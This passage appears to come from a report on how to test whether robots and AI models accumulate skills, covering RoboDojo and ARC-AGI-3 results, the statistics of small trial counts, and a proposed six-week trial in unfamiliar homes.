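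| At least one movement or kind of object missing | 4 | 0 |

This imaginary robot passes 12 of 20 tasks. The overall 60% hides the fact that it can't do anything with a truly unfamiliar part.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the middle group. Eight of the benchmark's 42 simulated tasks require skills that appear in the training data only in other contexts. In July 2026, the best of 30 robot policies succeeded in 1.67% of trials on these tasks, while people steering the simulated robot succeeded in 79.75%. On long tasks for which the policies had received demonstrations, the best policy succeeded in 14.92% of trials.

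Applying such a rule requires access to the training data. Generalist could search GEN-1.5's scenes for close matches, but nobody outside OpenAI can search GPT-6 Astra's training data. Testers without that access can instead build new objects after the model's training has ended, such as a jar with a latch that no shop sells.

Hidden test tasks only partly serve a similar purpose, because a developer who has never seen them can still train a model on thousands of similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of unfamiliar games, warns that earlier tests in the series became vulnerable as developers targeted them with training data.

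### What can look like progress

A robot that relies on a language model can improve just because its developer has replaced the model, as ASPIRE did with newer versions of Claude. Anthropic likewise attributed the improvement in its tests of Claude operating robot dogs to general scaling, not to any concerted work on robotics. Experimenters can control for this by using the same model version throughout, or by also giving any new version to a copy of the system that has no accumulated experience.

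Software settings can matter as much as the model. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with these settings. A test that erases a system's memory will therefore make the system look worse at building on what it has learned.

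Human help is easy to miss because a remote operator doesn't appear in a video. The surest check is an independent log of every connection to the robot, along with the hours of everyone who could have controlled it.

Showing only successful attempts can make an unreliable robot look excellent. If a robot succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 10%, a company that films 30 attempts has a 96% chance of recording at least one success. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O’Shei, 2026) criticises write-ups that include only the successful grasps and describes a planned remedy called RoboColosseum. Its organisers intend to offer 10,000 hours on more than 100 robots in 140 environments and to publish every attempt, including the failures.

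Many of the robot results so far come from companies testing their own products. Y Combinator's profile of Robocurve claims that "the field of robotics evals barely exists", though Robocurve has a business interest in that view. RoboDojo is better protected against bias because a non-profit foundation runs its leaderboard without commercial funding, and three people score each real-world trial without knowing which policy produced it.

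### What 20 trials can establish

Even an honest test can mislead if it is small. If a robot succeeds in a share p of n independent trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate, known as Wilson's interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Suppose a robot succeeds in 12 of 20 trials before a month of practice and 16 of 20 afterwards.

| Successes in 20 trials | Observed rate | 95% interval |
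|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 16 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

The apparent gain is 20 percentage points, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 44, so the robot may have learned a great deal or nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 60% to 80%, an experimenter needs about 80 trials before practice and 80 after. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% takes about 290 before and 290 after. Showing that a robot is at least 99% reliable takes about 300 consecutive successful trials.

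Repeated trials in one kitchen also give less information than the same number of independent trials, because the same lighting or awkward drawer affects every attempt. If m is the number of trials per home and ρ is the correlation between results in the same home, the effective number of trials is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 trials in each of ten homes and ρ = 0.2, the 200 trials give only about as much information as 42 independent ones, so adding homes helps far more than adding trials in the same homes.

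### ARC-AGI-3: learning the rules of a game

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn the rules and goal of a simple visual game without being told them. The system has to experiment, and later levels combine what it has found out with new complications.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes as well as on whether it succeeds. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, first had about 500 members of the public play the games. It set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who finished. As *VISTA* (2026) explains, a system gets full credit for matching the baseline, up to 115% for using fewer actions, and partial credit for using more. Later levels count for more, and a system can't use extra credit to make up for levels it didn't finish.

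In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup, which let it carry forward only the notes it wrote (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). With OpenAI's own memory features, its best score was 99.9%. In one run with those features, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with a similar setup.

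This is good evidence that a current model can explore and work out rules from the consequences of its actions. In a separate setup with a code interpreter, GPT-6 Astra built a small software library while playing a maze game. It began with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. These results are evidence against the claim that today's models can only repeat what people have shown them.

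But this kind of learning lasts for only one game. *PotARCin* (2026) notes that "skill acquisition" in the ARC series means inferring a rule within a task, not learning over a long period. The score doesn't measure whether playing 99 games helps a system learn the hundredth faster. An experimenter could test this by letting one copy of the system keep its notes between games, erasing another copy's, and comparing how many actions each needs.

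The games are also simulated, and ARC Prize acknowledges that their fixed rules and goals don't represent the complexity of the real world. Part of the original difficulty may have been visual. When *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated five of the games as text, as closely as possible, the older model Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level.

### RoboDojo: handling objects

RoboDojo covers much of what ARC-AGI-3 leaves out. In addition to simulated tasks, it has 18 real-world tasks, such as packing a backpack, hanging up mugs and inserting a charger, for three kinds of two-armed robot. Before each trial, an evaluator lines up the objects with a stored image so that every policy starts from the same scene.

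In July 2026, the best policies succeeded in 8.8% of simulated trials and 12.8% of real ones. Human operators succeeded in 76% and 100% respectively, though they had more than 1,000 hours of practice and had helped record the training data. Each policy had ten trials per real task, or 180 in all. The 95% interval for the best real result is about 9% to 18%, which is narrow enough to distinguish policies from human operators but not always one policy from another.

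When Chen and colleagues changed the objects, lighting, background and clutter in simulation, the leading policy's score fell from 21.98 to 1.57 out of 100. A robot that fails this badly when a table looks unfamiliar would struggle in a new home.

By December, a model from the Chinese company Manifold AI led the main simulation leaderboard with 36.05%, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). That is about four times July's best result, but people produced the gain by training and submitting new models. To show that a system accumulates skills, a leaderboard would have to test the same system before and after a period of its own experience.

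Real robots remain much harder. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo's real robots, taking about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, projects that the completion rate could reach nine in ten within a year at the pace since September, or about one in four at the slower pace of the past two years. The newest models do much better with robots than their coding scores predict, so Playground also believes that the leading laboratories now train their models specifically for robot use. If so, the benchmark tasks may be less novel to these models than to earlier ones.

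Artificial Analysis's simulated humanoid test is closer to a measure of learning, since each model practises and keeps only the files it wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 with partial credit, against 57.5 for Claude Fable 5.2. Testers could also use this design to measure forward transfer by letting a model take its files from nine tasks into the tenth and comparing it with a copy that starts with no files.

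新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for physical handling in Robots' Last Exam, a test based on jobs such as making milk tea and working a till. But no independent group appears to have followed a learning robot for weeks in homes that were new to it.

### A trial in unfamiliar homes

The following trial is this report's own proposal. An independent team places two identical robots with the same software in each of ten homes that the developer has never visited. Nobody replaces the underlying models during the trial. One robot in each home learns from its experience by changing its weights, its files or both, as the developer chooses. The team restores the other to its original state every night. The two robots work on alternate days for six weeks.

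The households ask for whatever they need, and the developer gets no list of tasks. Both robots have the same free hours, which the learner can use to practise what it chooses. The team logs every minute people spend on the robots, including remote control, repairs, waiting and help from the family. Each learner may learn only from what happens in its own home, since otherwise the trial would measure the learning of a whole fleet and the work of its engineers.

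At the end, the team retests 20 tasks from the first day to detect forgetting. It then gives both robots 12 surprise tasks, which outsiders wrote after the developer handed over the software. Some use objects made for the trial. Half take place in a home where neither robot has worked, so that knowledge of a particular home, such as where the plates are, isn't mistaken for a general skill. The team lets the restored robot learn during these tasks too, because otherwise there would be no N₀ to compare with. Each robot gets up to 50 attempts per task, and the videos are judged by people who don't know which robot is which.

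The team would publish its criteria in advance, for example:

| Verdict on the strong claim | Results |
|---|---|
| Refuted | In at least nine of ten homes, the experienced robot learns surprise tasks at least 1.5 times as fast, including tasks with unfamiliar parts and tasks in the new home. It keeps its old skills, gains some that nobody asked for or taught, and needs fewer human minutes per skill as the weeks pass. |
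| Supported | Several of the best available systems learn no faster than their restored twins, and the confidence intervals rule out a speed-up of more than 1.2. |
| Left open | The robot improves only in its own home, only on familiar tasks, only with constant teaching or at the cost of old skills, or the results vary too much to tell. |

If experience made no difference, the experienced robot would do better in nine or more of the ten homes only about 1% of the time. The thresholds of 1.5 and 1.2 are judgement calls, and a developer could reasonably argue for different ones before the trial but not after it.

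The standards for the first two verdicts differ because the claim is that no current system has a general way to accumulate skills. One clear success would disprove that claim, but one failure might only mean that the team had picked a poor robot.

If the learner did well, engineers could train a third copy using only the demonstrations and corrections that people gave during the six weeks. If this copy did as well as the learner on the surprise tasks, the robot's own attempts would have added little, and its progress would still have come from people.
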